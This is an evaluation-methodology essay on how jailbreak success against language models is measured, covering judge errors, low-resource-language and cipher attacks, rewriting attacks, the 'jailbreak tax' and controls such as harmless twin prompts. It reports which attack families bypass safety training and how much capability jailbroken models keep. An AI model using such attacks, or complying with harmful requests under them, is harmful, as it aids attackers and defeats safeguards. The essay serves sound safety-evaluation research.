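Wang and colleagues tried to measure understanding by having a judge model score, from 1 to 3, how relevant each response was to the harmful goal. The model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks had the lowest scores and the largest drop compared with direct requests, which the researchers took as confirmation that these models had not followed the prompt. But a refusal also fails to address the harmful goal, so it could lower the score in the same way, and a successful attack almost always produces a relevant response. The relevance score is therefore partly another measure of attack success, so it cannot fully explain why attacks succeed or fail.

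The researchers also found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, were much less likely to answer direct requests (a correlation of −0.71) but more vulnerable to one of the long-text attacks (+0.55) and to the attack over several turns (+0.54). This would be expected if more capable models both recognise openly harmful requests more often and follow elaborate prompts better. Neither MMLU nor the relevance score measures whether a model could follow a harmless request in the same disguise, so the study only partly controls for understanding.

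Its results on languages are easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues translated the 70 questions into six languages and found that small models were very rarely vulnerable in the least-resourced ones, such as Swahili. Larger models had typically been more vulnerable in such languages, a case of mismatched generalisation. The researchers call the small models' low rates a likely "capability deficit" and warn against reading them as safety. Small models that support many languages were relatively vulnerable in Arabic and Korean, which they can read but probably had less safety training in. Huang and colleagues' tests showed a similar pattern, with a peak between easy and hard codes.

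### Why size has no single effect

Larger models usually understand more prompts, which raises *u*, but they may also refuse more of the harmful requests they understand, which lowers *c*. The success rate is the product of the two, so as models get larger it can rise, fall, or peak at a middle size. *JailBound* (2026) reports a peak in three families. The 14B Qwen2.5, 9B Qwen3.5 and 12B Gemma models were each more vulnerable than both the smaller and the larger versions tested.

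When a comparison mixes model families, differences in training can hide any relationship between model size and jailbreak success. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the jailbreak success rate was 31% for a 3B Llama model, 18% for an 8B Llama and 62% for a 7B Mistral.

Counting every harmless response as robust can also make small models look more robust than they are. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the smallest model in each family looked the most robust when the researchers inserted a harmful question into its reasoning. But the smallest models were also the least distracted by the insertion, so they may have ignored the harmful question rather than refused it.

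*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because it compares models trained with the same recipe. Mean vulnerability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.78 at 150 million parameters, 0.70 at 300 million and 0.49 at 1 billion. The smaller models were less safe, at least against prompts that even the smallest could follow well enough to comply. To find out how much of a small model's apparent resistance comes from misreading, researchers could give harmful and harmless verse to a similar family of models, including some sizes that can read the verse and some that cannot.

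## How should responses be labelled so that misreading is not counted as safety?

Suppose researchers ask the cake assistant what the batter will look like when it comes out of the oven, and collect five responses. A keyword rule counts every response without a refusal phrase as a success. A binary judge labels a response unsafe if it talks about the cake. A graded judge scores each response from 0 to 1 according to how fully it answers the question.

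| Response | Keyword rule | Two-way judge | Graded judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't discuss cakes." | Failure | Safe | 0 |
| A description of a hot, empty tin | Success | Safe | 0 |
| "Your cake will look wonderful!" | Success | Unsafe | 0 |
| "The cake will be golden." | Success | Unsafe | 0.5 |
| A full description of a risen golden sponge | Success | Unsafe | 1 |
| **Success rate** | **80%** | **60%** | **30%** |

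Each judge is right by its own definition, but none has a separate label for the tin response, which misreads the request. The keyword rule gives it the same label as the full answer, and the other two judges give it the same label as the refusal. A judge needs at least one more label to distinguish misreading from safety.

### Separate rates for understanding and refusing

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the responses back into English. People then gave each response one of three labels, based on those of Wei and colleagues. A "bypass" response stays on topic and either encourages the harmful aim or offers at least one step towards it. A "reject" response recognises the harm and declines. "Unclear" covers nonsense, misinterpretations, and responses that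 discuss words in the request without either helping or refusing.

The last column below is simple arithmetic on their figures. It gives the share of bypasses among the responses that were not unclear.

| Language | Bypass | Reject | Unclear | Bypass, leaving out unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
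| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |

The attack success rate alone makes GPT-4 look about as safe in Guarani as in Bengali, although it refused 81% of the Bengali requests and only 18% of the Guarani ones. Hmong has a lower success rate than Zulu or Scots Gaelic, but GPT-4's clear responses in Hmong were nearly always bypasses.

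The labels do not perfectly separate understanding from refusal. If GPT-4 said that it didn't understand the language, the guidelines required annotators to label the response a reject, on the grounds that this was an implicit safety mechanism. Some of the unclear responses were to requests that GPT-4 could evidently read, because it translated them into English instead of answering them. Others were real misreadings, such as taking the word "script" to mean a play. Yong and colleagues did not analyse the causes, and they point out that the machine translation may have garbled some requests, in which case the failure is a fault in the test rather than evidence about GPT-4.

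Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, also used three labels but reported two rates. They had GPT-4 label each response as harmful, harmless (the model recognised the harmful aim and declined) or irrelevant, and calculated

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all responses

If the labels are correct, the following rate estimates *u* (understanding) and the harmful rate estimates *c* (compliance). The ordinary success rate is the product of *u* and *c*.

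GPT-4's harmful rate was at most 2% in nine widely used languages and between 25% and 38% in nine low-resource ones. Its following rate was at least 98% in the widely used languages and between 65% and 82% in the low-resource ones. The paper's introduction gives a harmful rate of 35% and a following rate of 80% for low-resource languages, but the figures for the nine low-resource languages average 30% and 74%.

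The results for Llama-2 7B show how much the ordinary success rate can miss. Shen and colleagues compared the base model, which had only been pretrained, with Meta's chat version. The last column is the product of their two average rates, so it is approximate.

| Model and languages | Harmful rate | Following rate | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, high-resource | 77.4% | 33.0% | 26% |
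| Chat, high-resource | 35.6% | 90.8% | 32% |
| Base, low-resource | 80.4% | 24.8% | 20% |
| Chat, low-resource | 57.0% | 36.8% | 21% |

In high-resource languages, Meta's training more than halved the harmful rate, but the success rate rose because the chat model followed nearly three times as many requests. Of the requests it followed, the chat model complied with a much larger share in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so its lower success rate in low-resource languages does not show greater safety. The paper states a slightly larger fall in the high-resource harmful rate than its before-and-after figures imply, but the difference does not change either comparison.

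The two rates still depend on assumptions. The following rate counts every refusal as a sign that the model understood the request, even if the model was only being cautious about unusual-looking text. The requests that a model can follow in a difficult language may be the simplest ones, and if so, the harmful rate might not hold for the rest once the model can understand them.

### Labels that do not assume a cause

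A separate label for invalid responses helps only if it affects the published result. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the responses of four models in 74 languages into safe, jailbreak and invalid. But its main measures divide jailbreaks by all responses, so an invalid response lowers the rate as much as a refusal does.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses into five categories: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. The description of the tin would be irrelevant, "Your cake will look wonderful!" would be unhelpful, and a prediction that the cake will come out as liquid would be incorrect. The finer categories help explain why attacks fail. For example, an attack that hides requests in code and encryption drew few refusals but many irrelevant and unhelpful responses, partly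 because weaker models could not handle the task.

However, Liu and colleagues define an irrelevant response as one in which the model failed to detect the harmful aim, and a judge can't tell from the text whether that happened. For example, a developer might have trained the assistant to change the subject whenever a user mentions cake, in which case its description of the tin would be a polite refusal.

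*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) uses a better codebook for this. Annotators read the whole response and first decide only whether it complies fully, partially or not at all. If it does not comply, they code the apparent reason separately.

The same separation would work for misreading. A judge can see that a response is off topic, including the literal readings of poems that judges in the verse study had to call safe. The judge needs evidence from outside the response to tell whether the model failed to recover the request.

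### Empty responses

Some responses are empty, which leaves nothing to label. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 94 prompts that try to override a model's instructions. It recorded no successful attacks on Phi-3 3.8B or Mistral 7B, but both models frequently returned empty responses, with no refusal message.

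Jaiswal and colleagues counted these empty responses as non-vulnerable, though they discuss them as a separate, hidden kind of failure. They attribute the empty responses to a safety mechanism that probably acts before the model starts to write, but did not test this. A filter outside the model could have blocked the prompt, or the model could have ended its response immediately. The test set-up could also be at fault, for example if the software cut off a long prompt or discarded the output.

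A technical fault is a serious possibility because the same study had trouble getting responses. In a second test, with 73 jailbreak prompts per model, Llama 3.2 1B timed out on 31 prompts and Qwen3 4B completed none. Counting timeouts in the total can also lower a published vulnerability rate considerably. Gemma 3 1B gave 49 vulnerable responses, which the paper reports as about 67% of the 73 prompts. But 20 prompts had timed out, and the model was vulnerable on 92% of the 53 it completed.

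*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) does the opposite, using a keyword screen that counts an empty output as a non-refusal. The paper does not treat a non-refusal as compliance, and it also uses a judge model that can flag a response as disrupted or uncertain. Still, the keyword screen would record no refusals from a model that crashed on every prompt, while the opposite rule would rate that model perfectly safe.

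Empty responses therefore need their own label, and researchers should record why the software stopped. They could also send harmless prompts of the same length through the same set-up. If those prompts also get empty responses, the cause probably has nothing to do with safety.

### Successful jailbreaks with empty content

A response can also count as a successful jailbreak while containing almost nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the 43% bypass rate that Yong and colleagues reported for Scots Gaelic. The original paper had printed the beginning of one response, which looked like the start of dangerous instructions. Souly and colleagues generated full responses and found them generally vacuous or incoherent.

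The two findings are compatible. Yong and colleagues counted a response as a bypass if it offered even one applicable step, so a vague answer could qualify. Such an answer shows that the model failed to refuse, but it gives an attacker little help.

Souly and colleagues argue that a judge should measure that help, because people who jailbreak a model usually want information they can use. To provide it, the model must be both willing and able. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that the major models refuse and that have checkable answers. A judge model gives each response three scores, which combine as follows:

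score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two scores range from 0 to 1. "The cake will be golden" might get 0.25 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing, which the formula averages to 0.5. An entirely convincing response with no specific content would also get 0.5, so "Your cake will look wonderful!" could score more than the zero in the table above. The formula has no separate term for relevance, so the judge has to notice that a detailed description of the tin answers a different question.

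The scores matched human ratings well. Five people rated 1,361 responses, and the researchers rescaled the median ratings to run from 0 to 1. On average, a keyword rule scored the responses 0.48 too high, a widely used GPT-4 judge 0.21 too high, and OpenAI's moderation tool 0.16 too low. StrongREJECT and the classifier released with HarmBench were both within about 0.01 of the human average.

Souly and colleagues then ran 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. Most produced low-quality answers and scored well below the success rates first claimed for them. But a few worked very well, and an attacker who could pick the best method for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on every model.

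Methods that overcome refusals may also make a model less capable. One test of this used Dolphin, a model that other developers had trained to comply with harmful requests. Because Dolphin complies without these methods, any fall in its scores when they are applied should come from reduced ability. The methods that best prevented refusals in the other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most, and they also reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless questions with known answers.

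StrongREJECT measures how much help an attacker gets, so it makes sense to score both a misreading and a refusal as zero. The average score alone therefore can't show whether safety training worked. But the judge already records refusals separately, so researchers could publish the refusal rate beside the average without any extra grading.

### How often judges are wrong

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges on two sets of responses that people had labelled. JADES, which divides a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, matched the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

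The second set is especially relevant to misreading because it excludes refusals, leaving only responses that are harder to judge. People had labelled 73 of its 330 responses as successes. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, classified 85.5% of the 330 correctly, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses, including 30 false alarms, and missed 18 successes. These errors largely cancel out in the success rate, which would be 26% instead of 22%, but they would matter more for identifying which responses were harmful.

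Both sets are in English and contain only responses from older models. Each was made by the developers of one of the judges, although JADES did best even on the set made by another judge's developers.

Judges can do much worse when successful attacks are rare. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-3B with random perturbations of 400 harmful requests and had two classifiers judge the same responses. Granite Guardian, a small guard model from IBM, flagged 4.4% of the responses, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. In a blind check of 500 responses, people judged only 14% of those flagged by Granite to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench. These two percentages are adjusted because the sample over-represented the rarer combinations of verdicts.

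However, Granite caught 85% of the harmful responses that at least one judge had flagged, while HarmBench caught only 30%, so HarmBench is not the better judge for every purpose. Both judges also missed some harmful responses. Of the responses that both had passed, 96 were checked and three were harmful. The judges had both passed 3.8 million responses, so at the same rate they would have missed about 119,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they caught between them.

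On this estimate, about 3.7% of all the responses were harmful, close to the 4.4% that Granite flagged, even though six in seven of its flags were false. A judge can apparently get the total roughly right while being wrong about most of the responses it flags. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on three responses, and Biroli's interval for the error rate is consistent with a true share of about 2% to 9%.

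### Why the errors distort comparisons between models

A judge's mistakes depend on the kind of response, and weaker models produce more muddled text, so the mistakes may distort the ranking of models as well as their success rates. If the judge made the same mistakes on every model, the success rates would be wrong but the ranking might still be correct.

Suppose a weak cake assistant complies with 10% of requests, refuses 30% and misreads 60%. A stronger one complies with 20%, refuses 75% and misreads 5%. A judge catches 90% of the compliant responses, never flags a refusal, but flags 30% of the misreadings because they mention ovens and tins. The measured success rates are

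weak assistant: 0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 27%

strong assistant: 0.9 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 19.5%

The judge ranks the weak assistant as more vulnerable than the other, although the weak assistant complies half as often. If the judge stopped flagging misreadings, it would rank them correctly, with rates of 9% for the weak assistant and 18% for the other. But a judge with only two labels would then call 91% of the weak assistant's responses safe, even though that assistant refused only 30% of the requests.

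Liu and colleagues' results include a real case of reversed rankings. The researchers tested four models on 200 requests with the attack that uses code and encryption, and five graduate students judged the responses by majority vote.

| Model | Keyword rule | GPT-4 judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 88% | 43% | 9.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.5% | 50% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 43% | 5% |
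| Vicuna 7B | 94% | 14.5% | 2% |

The keyword rule ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of the human judgments. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are too close to rank with confidence, but Llama-2 and Vicuna differ by more than three standard errors in the human judgments. Vicuna looks the most vulnerable by the keyword rule because its failed responses rarely contained a refusal phrase. The GPT-4 judge correctly gave Vicuna the lowest success rate, but it overstated that rate by 12.5 points for Vicuna and by 33 to 44 points for the others. Subtracting the same amount from every model's score would not correct these errors.

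Judge errors can also change which of two models looks safer. Biroli estimated how often a typical request would succeed on a single attempt against two sizes of Qwen2.5. By Granite's labels, the rate was about 4.6% for the 3B model and 1.2% for the 7B model, so the larger model looks safer. By HarmBench's labels on the same responses, the rates were 0.15% and 0.23%, which reverses the order. People checked responses from the 3B model only, so this audit cannot settle which order is right. Biroli also set the attack strength separately for each model, so neither order shows which model is safer in general.

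The industry consortium MLCommons found a similar ambiguity when it tested eight open models on 11 kinds of attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. But the share fell for three of the five larger models. Maple and colleagues say that these models may be robust, may have failed to interpret the altered prompts, or may have refused because of the prompt's form rather than its content. They add that the judges, which tended to label safe responses unsafe, may also be responsible.

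Researchers can measure the distortion by having people label a sample of each model's responses, then estimating the judge's errors separately for each model. The sample should include refusals, off-topic responses and partial answers, because the judge may treat each differently. It should also include many responses that the judge passed as harmless. In Biroli's audit, these were the least likely to be harmful, but they accounted for most of the estimated harm and nearly all of the uncertainty.

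## Which controls show whether a model understood the prompt?

Even a perfect judge can only label what a model wrote, so researchers need a second test to find out whether the model understood the prompt. This test keeps the prompt's form but changes something else, such as the subject of the request or the model's safety training.

The formula for verse multiplied *u*, the share of prompts a model understands, by *c*, the share of those with which it complies. But a model that understands a request and doesn't refuse it may still answer badly. Separating refusal from ability gives

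success rate = *u* × *w* × *q*

Here *w* is the share of understood requests that the model does not refuse, and *q* is the share of those unrefused requests that it answers competently. Each share is calculated only from the requests that passed the previous step, so the formula is exact as long as the model never competently answers a request it has misread.

Consider two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
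|---|---|---|
| Understood (*u*) | 40% | 95% |
| Not refused, if understood (*w*) | 80% | 35% |
| Answered competently, if understood and not refused (*q*) | 90% | 95% |
| **Success rate** | **29%** | **32%** |

Most studies would find no difference in success rate between Model A and Model B, because they would need about 2,200 requests per model for the gap to reach two standard errors. But Model A refuses only 20% of the requests it understands, while Model B refuses 65%. If a successor to Model A understood 95% of requests and nothing else changed, its success rate would be 68%, up from 29%. A successor to Model B that understood every request would reach only 33%.

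### Refusing what it did not understand

Counting refusals may not reveal the difference either, because a model can refuse a prompt it doesn't understand. Suppose both invented models always do this. Model A then refuses the 60% of requests it doesn't understand and another 8% that it does understand, or 68% in all. Model B refuses the 5% it doesn't understand and another 62% that it does, or 67% in all. The models have almost the same success and refusal rates, although B is more than three times as likely to refuse a request it understands. The following rate that Shen and colleagues used would be 100% for both, because it counts every refusal as a sign of understanding.

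Developers train models to decline questions they cannot answer as well as requests they should not answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats the two as separate behaviours. A model that responds to an obscure poem with "I can't help with that" could be declining because it cannot answer or because it should not.

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, encountered this ambiguity while studying a different failure. They gave 12 models scenarios in which new information made the usual safe action harmful. A judge model then read 121 responses, from 11 of the models, that had stuck to the usual action, and checked whether each took the new information into account. All the responses from ten models did, but only 59% of those from Llama-3.1 8B did. The researchers attribute its bare refusals to the limited capability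 of a small model.

A bare refusal is weak evidence that a model failed to understand new information, because it can understand the information without mentioning it. Choi and Kwon's harmless control is also evidence against a failure to understand. They added similar updates to common-sense questions and counted how often each model kept an answer that had been right before the update. Llama-3.1 8B did so 22% of the time, the same as the much larger Llama-3.3 70B. In the safety scenarios, the 8B model kept the old action 78% of the time and the 70B model 38%. The common-sense questions may have been easier to follow, but if the small model had general trouble with updates, it should have done worse than the 70B model on them too.

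### Harmless twins

A harmless twin has the same form as a jailbreak prompt but a subject the model has no reason to refuse. For the assistant that must not discuss cakes, a twin of the recipe question could describe making bread, refer to the dough only as "it", and ask what it will look like when it comes out of the oven. If the assistant describes a crusty loaf, it can evidently follow such references. If the assistant never refuses the twins, the share it answers correctly estimates *u* × *q*.

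Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because of their form, as GPT-4o did with requests written in the codes it understood best. Unless researchers separately label refusals of the harmless counterparts to harmful prompts, they will mistake these refusals for poor comprehension. In their test of GPT-4o on harmless MMLU questions, Souly and colleagues assumed that a jailbreak could not affect the model's willingness to answer.

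Twins can also be harder than the original questions for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reword school maths problems to involve harmful subjects, then reword them again to involve things like unicorns and magic potions. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn versions. The rewording may have garbled some problems and just made others unfamiliar. Comparing the harmful versions with the original problems would therefore have wrongly attributed errors caused by the rewording to the harmful subject. The unicorn versions are the fairer twin because they went through the same process.

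Control prompts are more likely to be too easy than too hard. A recipe that uses "it" once is a poor control for a jailbreak prompt with a long chain of references, and would make the model seem to understand more of the jailbreak prompts than it does. Researchers should match each control to its jailbreak prompt in length, number of references and amount of specialist vocabulary.

### Asking the model what the prompt means

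Researchers could also ask the model to restate each request in its own words, which tests the prompt itself rather than a substitute. But a safety-trained model may refuse to restate a harmful request, and that refusal is no better evidence about understanding than the original refusal. Being asked to restate a prompt may also make the model work through references it would otherwise have skipped, so researchers could overestimate how well it understood the prompt when it first answered.

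A model may restate a prompt correctly but be unable to use what it has restated. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed when they had to classify, write or edit examples of them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* describes a similar gap in a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, where models could translate a code accurately but struggled to reason while writing in it. Such a model has a high *u* and a low *q*.

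A failed restatement does not prove that the model misread the prompt, especially if the model is small. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities. For reasoning problems, the more demanding test required the model to write the answer, while the easier one only required it to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Models scored lower on the more demanding tests, and the gap tended to be widest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A test that requires restatement could therefore exaggerate the difference in understanding between small and large models.

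An easier test would offer the model four descriptions of the request and ask it to pick the right one. Guessing would give the right answer a quarter of the time, so if the model picks correctly for a share *s* of the requests,

*u* = (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75

Model A, which understands 40% of the requests, would pick the right description out of four for 55% of them. The wrong descriptions need to be close to the right one, because if only one of the four mentions baking, the model can choose it after recognising a single word. But if they are too close, the test becomes demanding again. Hu and Frank suggest that difficult wrong options may explain why another study found models better at writing answers than at choosing them.

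### The same model without safety training

The most direct way to measure refusal is to give the same prompts to a version of the model without safety training. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defines this "pre-mitigation" model as one that refuses nothing and is at least about as capable as the final version on uncontroversial subjects. Because it refuses nothing, its success rate is simply *u* × *q*. Dividing the final version's success rate by this leaves only *w*:

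*w* = success rate with safety training / success rate without it

This ratio is 0.288/0.36, or 80%, for Model A and 0.316/0.90, or 35%, for Model B. The method works even if the final version refuses every request it does not understand. Those requests fail on both versions, through either a refusal or an off-topic answer, so they do not add to either success rate.

The calculation requires the two versions to be equally good at understanding and answering requests. Suppose the version of Model A without safety training understood 50% of the requests, while the final version still understood 40%. The calculation would then give a *w* of 64%, and researchers would conclude that the final version refuses 36% of the requests it understands, when the true figure is 20%.

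A developer may not have a matching version, because some train for helpfulness and safety at the same time. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* points out that these developers would have to build a "helpful-only" model specially for testing. The order of training can also affect ability. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* trained models to refuse both unsafe requests and questions they could not answer. Teaching safety first made the models substantially less capable in general, while teaching it second preserved their capability.

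OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two kinds of safety training on a closely matched pair of models, which had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and otherwise the same post-training. It also compares two OpenAI products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in safety training but also in architecture, data and overall capability. The two comparisons gave broadly similar results, but only the matched pair can show that safety training caused a difference.

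Outside researchers usually have to use a substitute model. Souly and colleagues used Dolphin, for example, but its lower scores do not show how much jailbreak methods reduce GPT-4o's ability, because other developers built Dolphin from Mixtral, a different, open model.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by taking harmless questions with known answers and making models refuse them. The original model then serves as the version without refusals, and the known answers make responses easy to grade, with or without a jailbreak.

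The experiments used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder maths problems. To make the Llama 3.1 models refuse, the researchers either instructed them to avoid the subject or fine-tuned them on examples of refusals. The instruction made the 70B model refuse 99.6% of the school maths problems, but the 8B model only 69.5%. After fine-tuning, both models refused about 95%. Claude 3.5 Haiku had only Anthropic's own safety training, and it refused 92.8% of the maths problems that GPT-4o had reworded to involve harmful subjects.

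They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and measured how much accuracy each one cost:

jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

*B* is the original model's accuracy, and *J* is its accuracy under the jailbreak on the questions it did not refuse. If the cake assistant originally got 80% of baking questions right, and gets 60% right when it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%.

The tax varied widely between attacks. The most damaging attack on Llama 3.1 70B, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, reduced accuracy on school maths by 91% (92% according to the paper's abstract), from 93.9% to about 8%. Many-shot prompts and fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved accuracy. Countering the standing instruction with another instruction did not reduce accuracy at all, which shows that making the model refuse had not damaged its ability.

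An attack's tax was not clearly related to how often the attack succeeded. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers to more than 99% of the questions, but the tax was as high as 26%. Harder maths did not consistently increase the tax.

Part of the tax from rewriting may arise because the rewriting model alters the question. If it changes a number, the target can solve the new problem correctly and still be marked wrong. Nikolić and colleagues therefore told the rewriting model in some tests to change only the surrounding text. One attack that always included this instruction still had one of the highest taxes on school maths, so altered questions probably don't fully explain the tax, although the rewriting model may not always have followed the instruction.

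The tax also combines errors from misreading a prompt with errors in answering a prompt the model understood. A model that misreads half the prompts, answers those wrongly, and answers the rest as accurately as usual has a tax of 50%. So does a model that understands every prompt but gets only half as many answers right as usual. Asking each model to identify the question it was answering would distinguish the two cases.

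Taxes on different tests are not directly comparable, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. The original Llama 3.1 70B answered 79.2% of the biology questions correctly, and random guessing among four options would get 25% right. A jailbreak that left the model unable to understand anything would therefore have a tax of about 68% on this test, but close to 100% on the maths problems.

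### Does the tax shrink as models improve?

Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 8B and 70B models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the opposite for newer models. It covers five Claude models, 28 jailbreaks and five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues calculated

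relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

The table gives the losses calculated from the published accuracies. WMDP mainly tests recall, GPQA requires the most reasoning, and CloningScenarios covers multi-step laboratory work.

| Model | WMDP | GPQA | CloningScenarios | Mean of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 39% | 31% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 27% | 30% | 24.3% |
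| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 24% | 27% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 18% | 17% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 2% | 6% | 25% | 7.7% |

The mean loss falls at every step. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort was more accurate under the jailbreaks than Sonnet 4.5 was without them.

Its 7.7% depends heavily on CloningScenarios, however. The mean loss on the other four tests was only 3.5%, and the published percentages suggest that CloningScenarios has 33 questions. Another weakness is that relative loss can grow even when an attacker would receive better answers. On CloningScenarios, for example, maximum thinking effort raised Opus 4.6's accuracy under the jailbreaks from 63% to 73%, but it raised normal accuracy more, from 76% to 97%.

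Correcting for guessing widens the gap between the models. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that understood none of them could still score about 25%. Subtracting that 25% from both accuracies raises Haiku 4.5's loss on GPQA from 39% to 64%, but raises Opus 4.6's loss at maximum effort only from 6% to 8%.

Better comprehension explains much of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with precision on the task (*r* = 0.793). The tax alone cannot provide this evidence, but the correlation doesn't show how much of the loss comes from misreading, because a harder cipher could also make it harder to reason about a question that the model has decoded correctly.

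Losses were larger on tasks that require more reasoning. The mean loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on WMDP. To measure how much reasoning each test requires, Zhu and colleagues compared a model's normal accuracy when it reasoned first with its accuracy when it answered at once. Reasoning added about 25 percentage points on GPQA but only one on WMDP. For Sonnet 4.5 and the two Opus models, ranking the five tests by this measure gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss (a rank correlation of 0.90). For Haiku 4.5, the correlation was only 0.30, apparently because the model often failed to decode the question. This suggests that jailbreaks mainly reduce *u* in the weakest model and *q* in the stronger ones. Zhu and colleagues consider the link with reasoning suggestive, not conclusive, because they had only five tests.

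A preliminary experiment also tested longer research tasks, in which the model uses tools and delegates work to copies of itself. Under nine jailbreaks, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training scored 40% below its normal level on average. When the jailbreak required a cipher, the model often reverted to plain text, so this figure is a rough guide to what a more careful attacker could achieve.

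The two studies may disagree about model size because they used different attacks. A more capable model can read more ciphers, but it cannot recover information that a rewriting model has removed from the question. Unlike Nikolić and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak.

Nikolić and colleagues also left refusals out of the jailbreak tax, while Zhu and colleagues divided the number of correct answers by all the questions. If Haiku 4.5 refused a harmless question because the jailbreak looked suspicious, Zhu and colleagues' measure would count the refusal as lost ability. Some of the improvement from Haiku to Opus could therefore reflect fewer mistaken refusals.

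The results for Claude cover only one developer's model family and may not hold for others. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail to get past the classifiers that protect Anthropic's deployed models. The study therefore measures how much ability a model would keep if a jailbreak worked, without showing how often one does. It also assumes that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful requests.

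### A fair comparison of two models

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define exactly what they want to measure before comparing success rates. For comparing safety training, the relevant quantity is *w*, the share of understood requests that a model does not refuse. Both models should receive the same fixed prompts and the same number of attempts, because if prompts were rewritten for each model, the results would also depend on the rewriter's skill.

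The requests must be ones that the models should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test set and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Researchers should also make each request in plain language, with the same number of attempts, to see what the jailbreak adds. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried 160 plain requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

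Four more tests would then be enough to separate understanding, refusal and competence. The table shows the expected results for the two invented models, ignoring chance and judging errors.

| Test | Quantity measured | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right description of the request from four | *u* + (1 − *u*)/4 | 55% | 96% |
| Answer harmless twins | *u* × *q* | 36% | 90% |
| Jailbreak prompts, without safety training | *u* × *q* | 36% | 90% |
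| Jailbreak prompts, with safety training | *u* × *w* × *q* | 29% | 32% |

After the correction for guessing, the first test gives a *u* of 40% for Model A and 95% for Model B. Dividing the third result by *u* gives *q*, and dividing the fourth by the third gives *w*.

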